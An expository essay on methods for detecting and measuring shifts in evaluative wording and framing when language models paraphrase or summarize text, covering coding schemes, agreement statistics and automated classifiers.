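# Measuring value-laden word choice in model paraphrases and summaries

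## What value-laden wording is and what counts as a shift

Value-laden, or evaluative, wording conveys approval or disapproval of the thing it describes. People now ask language models (AI systems that write and rewrite text on request) to paraphrase, shorten and tone down other people's writing, and a rewrite can keep the facts right while changing the judgment expressed about them. Communication scholars have long studied such differences in the news as framing. Measuring whether their methods can also detect changes that a model makes in the same direction across many texts first requires some definitions.

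*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025), a benchmark for framing in news summaries, includes two one-sentence summaries of the same news story. The human-written one begins "Donkey, water buffalo and goat meat have been sold as burgers and sausages", places this in South Africa, and ends with "a study says". The other, which a summarization system produced, begins "South Africa has been hit by a growing scandal" and then mentions the sale of meat products. Pastorino and Moosavi point out that both can be compatible with the same facts. In the original story, the BBC's *South Africa study finds donkey meat sold as beef*, researchers at Stellenbosch University found undeclared species in 99 of 139 samples. A reporter could present this finding as a laboratory result or as a scandal, and further tests on the meat would not settle which is right. But "growing scandal" implies that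 somebody has done wrong and that things are getting worse, while the human-written summary reports what a study found.

### Loaded words and thick words

Philosophers call evaluative words "thin" if they do little except evaluate, as "good", "bad" and "wrong" do. Thick terms, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous", also describe. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, calling an act selfish means that it is bad in some respect and that the person put their own interests ahead of other people's to some degree.

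A loaded term is an evaluative word, such as "regime" or "skinny", that has a less evaluative counterpart with nearly the same reference, such as "government" or "slim". Edmonds and Hirst's *Near-Synonymy and Lexical Choice* groups such words into clusters that share a coarse meaning but differ in the finer points of denotation, attitude and style. Inkpen and Hirst's *A Lexical Knowledge-Base of Near-Synonym Differences* classifies the attitude as pejorative, neutral or favorable. Attitude and denotation tend to vary together. "Blunder" is harsher than "error", but it also implies accident and ignorance, so an editor who replaces "blunder" with "error" removes some information along with the criticism.

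Philosophers disagree about whether thick terms also have a neutral twin. On one view, the judgment in a word like "cruel" comes only from how people commonly use it, so it is a loaded word for something that could be described neutrally. John McDowell argued that the description and the judgment cannot always be separated. If "lewd" were a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider with no feeling for the sexual morality behind the word could learn the description and apply it to exactly the acts that insiders call lewd. McDowell thought that no such outsider could predict the insiders' usage, and concluded that no neutral description applies to exactly the same acts. But a person can accept that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it, which suggests that the description and the judgment are at least partly separable.

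If McDowell is right about "cruel", any neutral replacement changes which acts the sentence covers, so no one can remove all of the judgment and keep all of the facts. Even if he is wrong, someone has to find the neutral description and decide whether it states the same fact, and two careful people may disagree.

### Frames

Value-laden wording involves more than single words. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) writes that to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make ..." in a text, to promote a particular definition of a problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Salient here means noticeable, meaningful or memorable to an audience. Entman's example is American news coverage that used the Cold War frame, which presented foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as their source, condemned atheistic aggression and recommended American support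 for the other side. A single sentence can perform several of these functions or none. "Growing scandal" defines the meat sales as a problem and expresses a moral judgment, but offers no cause or remedy.

Frames also work by omission, and Entman holds that what a text leaves out may matter as much as what it includes. Pastorino and Moosavi label the human-written summary "Not Framed", though it leaves out how many samples failed and what the researchers thought of that. The label is therefore a little generous, and is better read as "no obvious interpretive slant" than as "no selection".

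Entman also warns that coders who simply add up positive and negative terms treat a word in the headline as no more influential than one in the ninth paragraph. He adds that a frame researchers find in a text may not influence its audience, because readers bring their own ideas to it. Researchers therefore need separate evidence to show a reader effect, meaning a change in readers' judgments or choices caused by a difference in wording.

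Framing researchers distinguish equivalency framing from emphasis framing. Equivalency framing presents logically the same information in different words, such as "two-thirds of voters favor the policy" and "one-third of voters do not." Emphasis framing selects or stresses different information about the same issue. For example, a politician can present family homelessness as a violation of children's right to safe housing or as a cost to emergency services (Brugman, 2025, *Equivalence and emphasis frames*). Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar write that communicators manipulate the presentation of information in equivalency framing and its content in emphasis framing.

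The line is not sharp. A speaker who mentions the two-thirds in favor may be signaling support for the policy, so two logically equivalent sentences can still give a listener different information, as Brugman notes. Swaps of loaded terms fall near the equivalency end but not at it, since "regime" and "government" are not strict synonyms. Summaries fall toward the other end, because nobody can shorten an article without selecting from it. A researcher who studies paraphrases can hope to hold the content fixed and attribute any difference in judgment to the wording. With summaries, the researcher has to separate the choice of words from the choice of facts. In the meat example, the system's sentence changes both by adding "scandal" and dropping the study.

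### What each task demands

Whether a change in evaluation is an error depends on what the user asked for.

Gohsen, Hagen and colleagues (2024), in *Task-Oriented Paraphrase Analytics*, found no agreed definition of paraphrase. Definitions in the literature range from conveying the same meaning in different words to talking about the same situation in a different way, and the review counts 25 separate tasks as paraphrasing. Some of these tasks are meant to change the evaluation. "Positive reframing", for example, turns the complaint "This was a bland dish" into a remark that the cook has made much tastier ones. Even one of the review's examples of strictly meaning-preserving paraphrase, a passage reworded to hide its author's style, turns "all the hell that a savage enemy could send" into "all the mischief", which few readers would call the same judgment. The strict definition is the useful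 one for measuring shifts, so unless the user asks for something else, a paraphrase should keep the source's evaluation as well as its facts.

A summary can't keep everything, but it should keep evaluation roughly in proportion to the source. It should not reduce a long report to its one angry quotation, or an angry editorial to a list of facts. Professional standards for abstracts support this. In ISO's *Documentation* (1976), an abstract represents a document "without added interpretation or criticism", which rules out introduction, or adding evaluation that the source lacks. NISO's *Guidelines for Abstracts* (1997) also tells abstractors to "retain the balance and emphasis" of the original, except in a "slanted abstract" for a specialized audience. This instruction also rules out attenuation, or weakening evaluation that the source contains.

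Both standards concern mainly scholarly and technical documents, so applying them to news needs justification. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, justify it on the grounds that journalists choose or quote morally charged words on purpose. In their example, a journalist quotes several organizations' harsh criticism of an American climate plan. The summary "The NGOs criticized the US plan" is accurate but loses the strength of the condemnation. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *P^3SUM*, take the same position on political stance and argue explicitly against summaries that "de-bias" an article.

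In a neutralization task, the user wants the evaluative wording removed and the facts kept, so the flat sentence about the NGOs becomes a success, or close to one. The same edit can therefore be an error in a summary and correct in a neutralization. Researchers do not always say which task they mean. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) counts a summary with a weaker partisan stance than its article as an improvement, whereas Liu and colleagues would count it as a failure. Both studies compare an article's stance with its summary's, but they differ on what a summary is for, and better measurement would not resolve that difference.

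### Three baselines

An evaluative shift is a difference in evaluation between a model's output and a baseline. Researchers use three baselines: the source text, a human-written version of the same content, and a stated standard of neutrality. The choice of baseline can change whether an output counts as shifted.

- Source: "The regime's reckless dam project has displaced 4,000 villagers."
- Model's rewrite: "The government's risky dam project has displaced 4,000 villagers."
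- Human-written version: "The government's dam project has displaced 4,000 villagers."
- Neutrality standard: writers may mention hazards but may not assign blame in their own voice.

The rewrite shows attenuation relative to the source, because it replaces "regime" with "government" and drops the blame implied by "reckless" by using "risky" instead. It shows introduction relative to the human version, because it adds "risky". It passes the neutrality standard but would fail a stricter one that banned every unattributed warning, so a neutrality baseline means little unless its rule is written down.

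The meat story is a real example of the same problem. Compared with the human-written summary, "growing scandal" is an addition. But the phrase appears in the BBC article, where it refers to horsemeat in Europe, and the system's sentence applies it to South Africa. Judged against the source, the error is therefore at least partly factual. The article does contain harsh words about South Africa, including a university statement about "fraudulent meat products", so a summary could have expressed some alarm and still been faithful. The human-written "summary" is the article's opening sentence, which was not written to represent the tone of the whole article. The source also varies, because the BBC changed the article six times, and a researcher's remark that mislabelling is "commonplace" appears in the third version but not in the fourth.

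Liu and colleagues ran an automatic classifier, which labels a text left, center or right, on news articles and their human-written reference summaries. The summary received a different label from its article in 57% of cases in one collection and 60.8% in another. If these figures are right, a model that imitated the human summaries perfectly would still fail the source test more than half the time. However, some of the measured disagreement is probably classifier error. In the second collection, which consists of one-sentence summaries of BBC stories, 37.8% of the summaries moved the full distance from left to right. BBC staff are unlikely to have changed the politics of their own stories that often, and it is more likely that a single sentence gives the classifier too little to go on.

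The natural baseline for a paraphrase or summary is the source. For a summary, a human version also helps check how much change ordinary editing produces. A neutralization needs two baselines, the stated standard for its wording and the source for its facts.

One shifted sentence proves little about a model. A shift is systematic if it recurs in one direction over many texts. A model that weakens the evaluation in 30 summaries out of 100 and strengthens it in another 30 is unreliable, but its shift is not systematic. If it weakened the evaluation in 50 and strengthened it in 10, the shift would be systematic. Averages can hide a systematic shift. If a model softens criticism of one party and sharpens criticism of another by the same amount, its average shift is zero. A shift that treats one party, group or viewpoint differently from another is a directional asymmetry, and a researcher can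 find it only by scoring the groups separately.

### Kappa, F1 and Cohen's d

Research on evaluative wording uses Cohen's kappa to measure how far two people, or a person and a machine, agree in their labels beyond chance. Suppose two coders label the same 100 sentences as evaluative or not. They agree that 20 are evaluative and 60 are not, and each marks 10 others as evaluative that the other does not. They agree on 80% of the sentences. But each coder labelled 30% of the sentences evaluative, so two people labelling at random at those rates would be expected to agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was possible above chance: (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pastorino and Moosavi report a kappa of 0.616 between expert labels and the majority vote of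 three language models. By a common rule of thumb that is "substantial" agreement, though the experts and the models still differ on a good many summaries. High agreement also does not show that the labels are correct, because two coders can make the same mistake.

The F1 score applies when one set of labels serves as the answer key. If a text contains 10 loaded words and a program flags 8 words, 6 of them correctly, its precision (the share of flags that are right) is 6/8 = 0.75, and its recall (the share of loaded words it found) is 6/10 = 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / (0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a program can't score well by flagging everything. Liscio and colleagues asked three language models to list the morally charged words in news articles and compared the lists with human annotations. On a scale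 of 0 to 100, the models' F1 scores were between 22 and 24, and a smaller model trained on such annotations reached 47. These scores are modest, perhaps partly because people disagree about which words are morally charged.

Cohen's d, a natural measure for experiments on readers, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group. Suppose readers of a neutral article rate a minister at 50 on average on a 100-point scale, readers of a loaded version average 45, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 20. Then d is 5/20 = 0.25, a small effect by the usual convention, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the neutral article will rate the minister higher than a randomly chosen reader of the loaded one about 57% of the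 time, compared with 50% if the wording had no effect.

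## How discourse analysts code evaluative wording

Kappa and F1 are calculated from labels, and discourse analysts have several schemes for assigning those labels. Four are useful for comparing a model's output with its source: appraisal theory, the analysis of grammatical agency, frame coding and moral-word coding. Coders look for different features under each scheme, so a rewrite can seem unchanged under one and clearly shifted under another.

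### Appraisal theory

Appraisal theory, which the linguists James Martin and Peter White set out in *The Language of Evaluation* (2005), divides evaluative language into three systems. Attitude is the evaluation itself, and includes affect (feelings, as in "happy" or "scared"), judgement (of people's character and behavior, as in "brave" or "unfair") and appreciation (of things, as in "beautiful" or "boring"). Engagement is how a writer treats other people's views. For example, "the minister claimed" distances the writer from the minister's view, while "the minister said" does not. Graduation is strength, which a writer can raise with "extremely" or lower with "slightly".

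The categories have several levels of subcategories. Judgement, for example, divides into esteem (whether a person is capable, resolute or unusual) and sanction (whether a person is honest and ethical), and each of these divides again. *Annotating Expressions of Appraisal in English* (Read, Hope and Carroll, 2007) uses 32 labels at the finest level.

A coder finds an evaluative expression, marks where it begins and ends, assigns a category and records whether the evaluation is positive or negative. Fuoli (2018), in *A stepwise method for annotating APPRAISAL*, builds these tasks into a seven-step procedure. Researchers choose the categories they need, set up annotation software and write a manual for the kind of text they are studying. They then test how consistently coders apply the manual and revise it, repeating both steps until agreement stops improving. After that, they annotate the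 whole collection and analyze the results.

It is hard to mark where one evaluation ends and the next begins. Fuoli gives the example of a company that advertises "a steadfast commitment to the highest standards of ethics, safety, and corporate citizenship". One coder could mark that phrase as a single evaluation and another could find five in it. Anyone who counts evaluations before and after a rewrite first has to decide how to divide such phrases.

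Coders also have to decide how to handle evaluation that no single word expresses. Martin and White call explicit evaluation "inscribed" and implied evaluation "invoked". In an advertisement for a music player, "thin" and "light" are praise, though in most contexts they only describe.

The target of an evaluation can also be hard to identify. When a reviewer calls a film "deeply intelligent", a coder could label it appreciation of the film or judgement of its director. Fuoli discusses a rule by the linguist Geoff Thompson, who takes the target at face value, so any evaluation of a film counts as appreciation. The rule also covers nominalizations, which are actions turned into nouns, such as "implementation". Fuoli doubts that the rule always helps, since praise for a firm's "disciplined implementation" of its strategy is plainly praise for the firm.

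### Grammatical agency

Critical linguists, among them Roger Fowler, study how grammar affects the way a sentence presents responsibility. "The company evicted the tenants" makes the doer the subject. "The tenants were evicted by the company" puts the tenants first but still names the doer. "The tenants were evicted" leaves the doer out, and "the eviction" need not name either party. None of these versions contains an evaluative word, but they differ in how clearly they show whom to hold responsible.

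To code agency, an analyst lists the actions in a text and records who did each one, whom it affected, and whether it is expressed as an active verb, a passive verb or a noun. The analyst should also check whether the doer appears nearby, because a rewrite that names the doer one sentence earlier has not hidden it. Some omissions are innocent, such as "The suspect was arrested", which leaves out the police because readers can infer them. A doer dropped from the rewrite is therefore better evidence of an evaluative shift when the action deserves praise or blame and readers can't work out who was responsible.

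Coders should agree more easily on whether a verb is passive than on whether a phrase is disapproving, but they still have to interpret whether the passive softens the blame.

### Frame coding

In 1993, Zhongdang Pan and Gerald Kosicki proposed one of the most thorough ways of coding frames. *Qualitative News Frame Analysis* (Linström and Marais, 2012) summarizes their method, in which coders examine four structures in a news story. Syntactical structure is the arrangement of the story's parts, of which the headline is the most powerful. Script structure is how the story recounts an event, including who did what and when. Thematic structure is how supporting statements relate to a central theme, and rhetorical structure is the choice of style and words. Coders also note whom the journalist quotes, how the story identifies those people and where the quotations appear.

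Matthes and Kohring (2008), in *The Content Analysis of Media Frames*, point out that a coder has to fill in a table for every text, proposition by proposition, which is hardly practical for a large collection. It is also unclear how the entries combine into a frame.

*The Media Frames Corpus* (Card, Boydstun and colleagues, 2015) labels thousands of American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage with 15 broad "framing dimensions", such as economic, morality, legality and quality of life. For each article, a coder marked every dimension present, highlighted the passages that signalled it, and chose one primary frame for the headline and one for the whole article.

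These dimensions don't record which side a text takes. An article arguing that immigrants drain the public budget and one arguing that they add to it can both receive the label "economic", so a rewrite could reverse the writer's opinion without changing any labels. *Generalizability of Media Frames* (2025), which applies a shortened version of the same codebook to other news, cites a related criticism that such broad categories may not separate a frame from the issue itself.

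Matthes and Kohring's alternative suits comparisons better. They break a frame into the elements of Entman's definition, such as the main actor, who gets the blame for risks, and whether the overall judgment is positive or negative. Coders record these elements instead of trying to recognize a whole frame. A statistical procedure then groups articles with similar combinations, and the researchers interpret the groups as frames. A researcher comparing a source with a rewrite could skip the grouping and check whether the rewrite changes who gets the blame.

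### Moral words

Moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and colleagues developed, sorts moral concerns into five pairs: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. Coders mark each morally charged word and record its pair and whether it names a virtue or a vice. They code "cruel" as a vice under care and harm, and "loyal" as a virtue under loyalty and betrayal.

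Moral words are different from moral frames. Boydstun, Card and colleagues (2014), in *Tracking the Development of Media Frames within and across Policy Issues*, define a morality frame as any perspective that comes from religious doctrine, duty, honor or another sense of ethics. A flat report that bishops opposed a bill on religious grounds fits this definition, but a moral-word coder might mark little in it. Moral-word coding also leaves out non-moral evaluation, such as "clumsy" or "boring".

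### One rewrite under every scheme

Both of these sentences are invented:

- Source: "The company cruelly evicted 40 families on Tuesday, days before Christmas, after a court approved the plan, and tenants said it had betrayed them."
- Rewrite: "After court approval, the harsh eviction of 40 families took place on Tuesday, and tenants claimed that they had been betrayed."

The rewrite states nothing false, and a fact-checker would probably pass it.

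Under appraisal theory, "cruelly" is a negative judgement of the company's ethics. "Betrayed" is another, attributed to the tenants and introduced neutrally by "said". "Days before Christmas" has no evaluative word but can make the reader think worse of the company, so it counts as invoked judgement if the manual allows for that. In the rewrite, "harsh" is weaker than "cruelly" and describes the eviction, so Thompson's rule codes it as appreciation, while a manual that codes by word meaning would still call it judgement. "Betrayed" no longer has a target, and "claimed" suggests that the tenants may be wrong.

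A coder looking at agency finds that the company is the subject of two active verbs in the source, one for evicting and one for betraying. The rewrite turns the eviction into a noun, uses "had been betrayed" without naming who did it, and leaves the court as the only institution in the sentence.

A coder who follows Pan and Kosicki finds differences under all four headings. The court's approval has moved to the front, the "who" and part of the "when" are missing, the wording has changed, and the eviction now reads mainly as the result of a legal decision. The coder can record all of these changes with the scheme but can't use it to measure how large they are overall.

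A coder using the Media Frames Corpus dimensions would probably find morality, quality of life and legality in both the source sentence and the rewrite. The primary frame might shift to legality in the rewrite, though coders could reasonably disagree. One sentence is also an unfair test of a codebook meant for whole articles. A coder looking for moral words finds one word for harm and one for betrayal in each sentence.

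| Change | Appraisal | Agency | Pan and Kosicki | Media Frames Corpus | Moral words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cruelly" becomes "harsh" | caught | missed | caught | missed | only if coders grade strength |
| the company disappears | only if coders record targets | caught | caught | missed | missed |
| "said" becomes "claimed" | caught | missed | caught | missed | missed |
| "days before Christmas" goes | only if coders mark implied evaluation | missed | caught | missed | missed |
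| court approval moves to the front | missed | missed | caught | perhaps, as a new primary frame | missed |

For paraphrases, the best choice seems to be appraisal coding with recorded targets, combined with agency coding. Together they can catch every change here except the change in order, and the results are easy to count. Summaries also need some form of frame coding to catch changes in selection and order.

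### How far coders agree

All of this assumes that another coder would mark the sentences the same way. Read and colleagues tested this by having two annotators who knew appraisal theory well mark 38 book reviews from British newspapers. One made 3,176 annotations and the other 2,886. They agreed on which words were evaluative with an F-score of 0.70, with each annotator in turn as the answer key and any overlap counted as a match. When the category had to match too, the scores were 0.52 for affect, 0.59 for judgement and 0.57 for appreciation. Read and Carroll give the same figures in the journal version, *Annotating expressions of Appraisal in English* (2012). When agreement was scored across all 32 labels, the overall score fell to 0.40.

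These scores overstate how much the annotators disagreed about categories. When both marked the same words, they chose different categories (affect, judgement or appreciation) about 24% of the time. Much of the remaining disagreement was about whether to include a phrase in the analysis.

Two annotators disagreed about a review that described the painter Vermeer as "neglected and wronged by critics". One coded "wronged" as affect, reading it as the artist's unhappiness, and the other coded it as judgement, reading it as a reproach to the critics. Coders could disagree in the same way about "betrayed" in the eviction example.

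Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*, found much lower agreement among beginners. Over a semester, 24 undergraduates learned appraisal theory and labelled the sentences of 22 TED talks, with two students per talk. An experienced linguist labelled a sample of 440 sentences as the answer key. Three language models also labelled sentences. The table gives the average agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works like kappa but allows more than two coders.

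| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Qwen and the linguist | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Llama and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Mistral and the linguist | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to look for values of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.80. None of the figures in the table is close to 0.80. The students were not native speakers of English and did not discuss their coding in pairs afterwards, so these figures are probably near the low end of what training can achieve.

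Judgement was the hardest category for the students. They often lost track of what was being evaluated, as when one student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation and the other labelled it as judgement. The models found between 84% and 90% of the affect sentences but only 16% to 22% of the judgement sentences, and they labelled many cases of judgement and appreciation as affect. This is a serious error for detecting shifts, because if a rewrite turned "the minister lied" into "voters are angry with the minister", a model that labelled both as affect would report no change. However, these three models are well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models could do.

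The best-known figure from Imamovic and colleagues is an F1 of 0.77, which Qwen reached after further training on the linguist's labels. This score covers only whether a sentence is evaluative. The reported accuracy and recall imply that nearly three in five test sentences were evaluative, so a program that called every sentence evaluative would score about 0.73. On the three categories, the further-trained model's average F1 was 0.30, and it got the full set of labels right for about 4% of sentences. The labels also reflect one person's reading, so even a perfect score would mean only that the model agreed with that person.

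How closely coders agree on frames depends heavily on the task. The coders in *The Media Frames Corpus* agreed only slightly better than chance on exactly which passages signalled a frame, with alphas between 0.08 and 0.23. Card and colleagues call this measure overly harsh because the coders had no instructions on where a passage should start and stop. In *Conflicts, Villains, Resolutions* (2023), four annotators reached an alpha of 0.52 on yes-or-no questions about frames and 0.40 on whether an article contained a given narrative role. Two coders in *Computational frame analysis revisited* (2025) agreed much more closely, with a kappa of 0.84 on seven frames, but they had instructions to look for explicit frames and ignore inferred connotations.

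Some high agreement scores also come from a formula that can give higher values than ordinary kappa. *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026) reports an average of 0.71 for nine frames in coverage of the war in Ukraine, using a version of kappa that always sets chance agreement at 50%. The coders mostly agreed that a frame was absent, which is easy when most frames are absent from most articles. If the disagreements split evenly between the coders, ordinary kappa pooled over all the labels would be about 0.64.

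### Mistakes and honest differences

Low agreement can mean that the coding is unreliable. It can also mean that readers understand the text differently, in which case averaging their answers loses information. Card and colleagues try to reduce mistakes, but they regard much of the remaining variation as valid and keep it in their data. In one editorial on immigration, their two coders agreed exactly on which passages used an economic frame, but one read the opening paragraph as policy prescription and the other as public opinion.

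There is good evidence for plain error. One of the TED students marked "we got really badly lost" as not evaluative at all, which is hard to defend as a reading. And in *The Media Frames Corpus*, agreement on the primary frame of immigration articles was significantly higher once the guidelines had matured and coders received more feedback. If all the disagreement had been honest, better guidelines should not have helped so much. (Though coders can also learn to conform.)

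There is also good evidence that coders can disagree without either being wrong. Two researchers coding headlines for *Framing the News* (2023) reached an agreement of 0.58, and when they reviewed their disagreements, they found that both had valid arguments in some cases. "Wronged by critics" describes both the artist's grievance and the critics' conduct, so a scheme that allows only one label per phrase forces a disagreement.

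Fuoli's procedure has the same coder label the same text twice, some time apart. He proposes this for a different purpose, but it also helps distinguish these causes of disagreement. A coder who contradicts her own earlier labels is making mistakes or guessing. If two coders each repeat their own labels but still differ from each other, they more likely interpret the text or understand the manual differently.

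Researchers can also raise agreement by leaving out too much of what they need to measure. Telling coders to ignore connotations produced the kappa of 0.84, but connotation is much of what a paraphrase can change. A coder following that instruction would have to ignore "days before Christmas". It seems better to code explicit and implied evaluation separately, demand high agreement on the explicit part, and report the spread of answers on the implied part. If all five coders see blame in a source but only three see it in the rewrite, a majority vote records no change, while the spread shows that the blame has become less obvious.

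### Coding a source and its rewrite

Comparing two versions of a text makes some of these problems milder and adds new ones. Random coding errors mostly make shifts look smaller. Suppose 40% of the clauses in the sources are evaluative but only 20% in the rewrites, and coders catch 80% of evaluative clauses and wrongly flag 10% of the others. They will report 38% and 24%, a drop of 14 points instead of the true 20. With enough texts, a researcher with mediocre coders can still detect a large shift but will underestimate it.

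Errors that favor one version are worse, because they can make a shift appear where there is none. A coder who expects models to be bland may find a text bland because they know a model wrote it. Coders should not know which version is the source, and mixing in rewrites by human editors makes it harder to guess. Matthes and Kohring make a similar argument for coding elements separately, since coders who don't know which frame they are coding are less likely to find the one they expect.

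Each coder should also handle both versions of a text, or at least equal numbers of sources and outputs. In *The Media Frames Corpus*, the average number of frames a coder found per article ranged from 2.0 to 3.7. If the most generous coder read the sources and the strictest read the outputs, a model that changed nothing could seem to have deleted nearly half the frames. Coders may remember the first version when they see the second, so the two should appear some time apart, in random order, with other texts in between.

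Researchers need to choose the units of analysis before coding starts. Much of the disagreement about appraisal is over where an evaluation starts or whether there is one, so researchers can divide both texts into clauses and ask every coder about the same clauses. Clauses work better than sentences because one sentence often holds several evaluations, and two coders may each label a different one. Imamovic and colleagues also recommend that coders mark the expression that prompted each label. For summaries, someone has to match each summary clause to its origin in the source and list the source clauses that have no match. Results should be reported as rates per clause, or a summary will seem milder simply because it is shorter.

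With only two coders, researchers can see disagreement but can't tell whether one coder is eccentric. Three coders are a sensible minimum, and five or more are better if the variation between coders is one of the reported results. *Generalizability of Media Frames* keeps each annotator's labels separate and tests models against each annotator, so later researchers can judge for themselves who was right.

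## Turning coding into automated measures

A team of careful coders can compare a few hundred texts with their rewrites, but audits of language models often involve thousands, so researchers use software for most of the coding. The tools include word lists, sentiment classifiers, trained bias detectors and model judges, which are language models that label or score the evaluation in a text. These tools usually score one text at a time. Researchers then look for a shift by comparing the original's score with the rewrite's, so an error in either score can look like a shift.

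### Word lists

The simplest program counts the words in a text that are on a list of evaluative words, then divides by the text's length. Anyone can inspect the list, and the program gives the same text the same score every time.

A word list can still give the wrong answer. In the invented eviction example, the rewrite changed "cruelly evicted" to "harsh eviction" and kept "betrayed". A list that covers all forms of "cruel", "harsh" and "betray" matches two words in each version. But the source has 24 words and the rewrite has 21, so the score rises from 8.3 to 9.5 loaded words per 100. By this measure the rewrite is slightly more loaded than the source, although it softens the criticism and never mentions the company.

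Word lists also ignore context. A program that counts "cruel" will count it in "the minister denied that the policy was cruel". A count doesn't show whom a word describes, either. *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) discusses an earlier study of American news about Somalia, which tracked how often reporters used the word "warlords". SUFA instead pairs each modifying word with the noun it modifies, as in "warlord Barre". Such pairs would help in comparing a source with its rewrite, because they would change if "reckless" moved from the minister to the opposition, while a plain count would not.

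For narrow questions, a word list can be the best tool. A researcher who wants to know how often a model replaces "regime" with "government" needs only a short list of such swaps and a program that finds them.

### Sentiment classifiers

A sentiment classifier labels a text as positive, neutral or negative. One older type, Naive Bayes, learns from labelled examples how common each word is under each label. If "scandal" is five times as common in negative texts as in positive ones, each appearance of the word multiplies the odds of "negative" over "positive" by five. The weakness of Naive Bayes, as *Computational frame analysis revisited* describes, is that it treats words as independent and ignores their order. "The court cleared the minister of cruelty" and "the minister cleared the court of cruelty" get identical scores. Newer classifiers, such as those built on the language model BERT,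 process each word in context and can tell these sentences apart.

A second problem, which better reading does not solve, is that sentiment differs from evaluation. "The earthquake killed 40 people" is bad news in neutral words. A summary that leaves out the death toll will probably get a more positive score, even though the writer's judgment has not changed. Broader measures of tone have the same problem. In *The Media Bias Detector*, Haider, Tohidi and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to rate the tone of more than 140,000 American news articles. They note that their ratings reflect both which events a publisher covers and how it words the coverage. The problem mainly affects summaries, since a paraphrase should keep the facts fixed.

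Tone is still worth measuring. *Human-Centered AI for Exploring Global Framing Patterns in Climate Disaster News* (Reiter and Rudisch-Sommer, 2026) cites Tohidi, Haider and Watts (2025) as showing that changes in tone can alter readers' interpretations even when the facts stay the same.

A classifier can also have political leanings. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026), which uses a language model to analyze media bias, warns that such models carry biases too. One simple check is to swap the names of two parties in otherwise identical sentences and see whether the labels change. If they do, the classifier can't be trusted to find a directional asymmetry, because the asymmetry may come from the classifier itself.

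### Trained bias detectors

A trained detector is a classifier trained on texts labelled for bias or framing. It can do well on texts like those it learned from. Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi (2024), in *Decoding News Narratives*, trained FLAN-T5 Large, a fairly small language model, on headlines about American gun violence. The detector correctly labelled 78.8% of test headlines from that collection, but 68.8% of 157 headlines about other subjects. Labelling all 157 "framed" would have scored 52.9%.

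*Towards algorithmic framing analysis* (2025) compared a BERT-based classifier with human coders and also found that its reliability varied significantly from one dataset to another. This is a serious problem for anyone auditing a language model, because most detectors are trained on human-written news, and their scores on it are weak evidence of how well they will label model-written text.

Some kinds of framing are harder to detect than others. *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026) used trained detectors on French headlines and had two outside annotators relabel 499 of them. The annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.680 on whether a headline used any device to make something more salient. On one subset, the annotators and a language model agreed at only 0.424, modestly below the model's overall figure. Among the individual categories, agreement was weakest for "us-vs-them" framing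 (0.408), a category that a study of directional asymmetry would particularly need.

### Model judges

A model judge needs no training examples. The researcher writes an instruction and the model returns a label or score. This makes the method cheap and flexible, but the result depends on the instruction's wording.

Pastorino, Sivakumar and Moosavi tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 on 2,594 headlines about gun violence, of which human coders had labelled almost exactly half as framed. They varied the wording of the request, and in some versions added a definition of framing. Their reported accuracy and F1 scores make it possible to work out how many headlines GPT-4 flagged each time:

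| Instruction to GPT-4 | Accuracy | Share of headlines flagged as framed |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 58.4% | 69% |
| No definition, different wording | 60.6% | 25% |
| With a definition | 63.8% | 55% |
| With a definition, different wording | 62.6% | 37% |

When the researchers reworded the request, the share of headlines flagged fell from 69% to 25%, though accuracy hardly changed. The choice of model made as much difference. With the first instruction, GPT-3.5 flagged only about 10% of the headlines. A framing rate measured with one prompt and one model therefore partly reflects the prompt. Including a definition narrowed the gap. Accuracy was highest, at 66.9%, when the researchers also showed GPT-4 eight varied examples and asked it to explain its answers.

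These accuracies are low partly because the labels used for scoring did not match the question. The original coders marked which of nine aspects of gun violence each headline raised, such as mental health or politics, and Pastorino and colleagues counted a headline as framed if it raised any of them. "Shopify bans sale of certain firearms, accessories" counted as framed, though it is hard to see what interpretation it promotes. The researchers reviewed 1,300 headlines and set aside 134 with contestable labels. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 20% of those headlines and 78% of a set of clear ones. Random guessing would match about half, so 20% suggests that the model and the original coders used different definitions.

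GPT-4 also repeatedly mistook emotional language for framing. It flagged the headline "This list of lives lost in mass shootings grows longer ..." on the grounds that it evokes "empathy and sadness". An audit with the same error would count a faithful summary of a sad story as slanted. Current models are several generations newer and may well make this mistake less often, but that needs to be tested.

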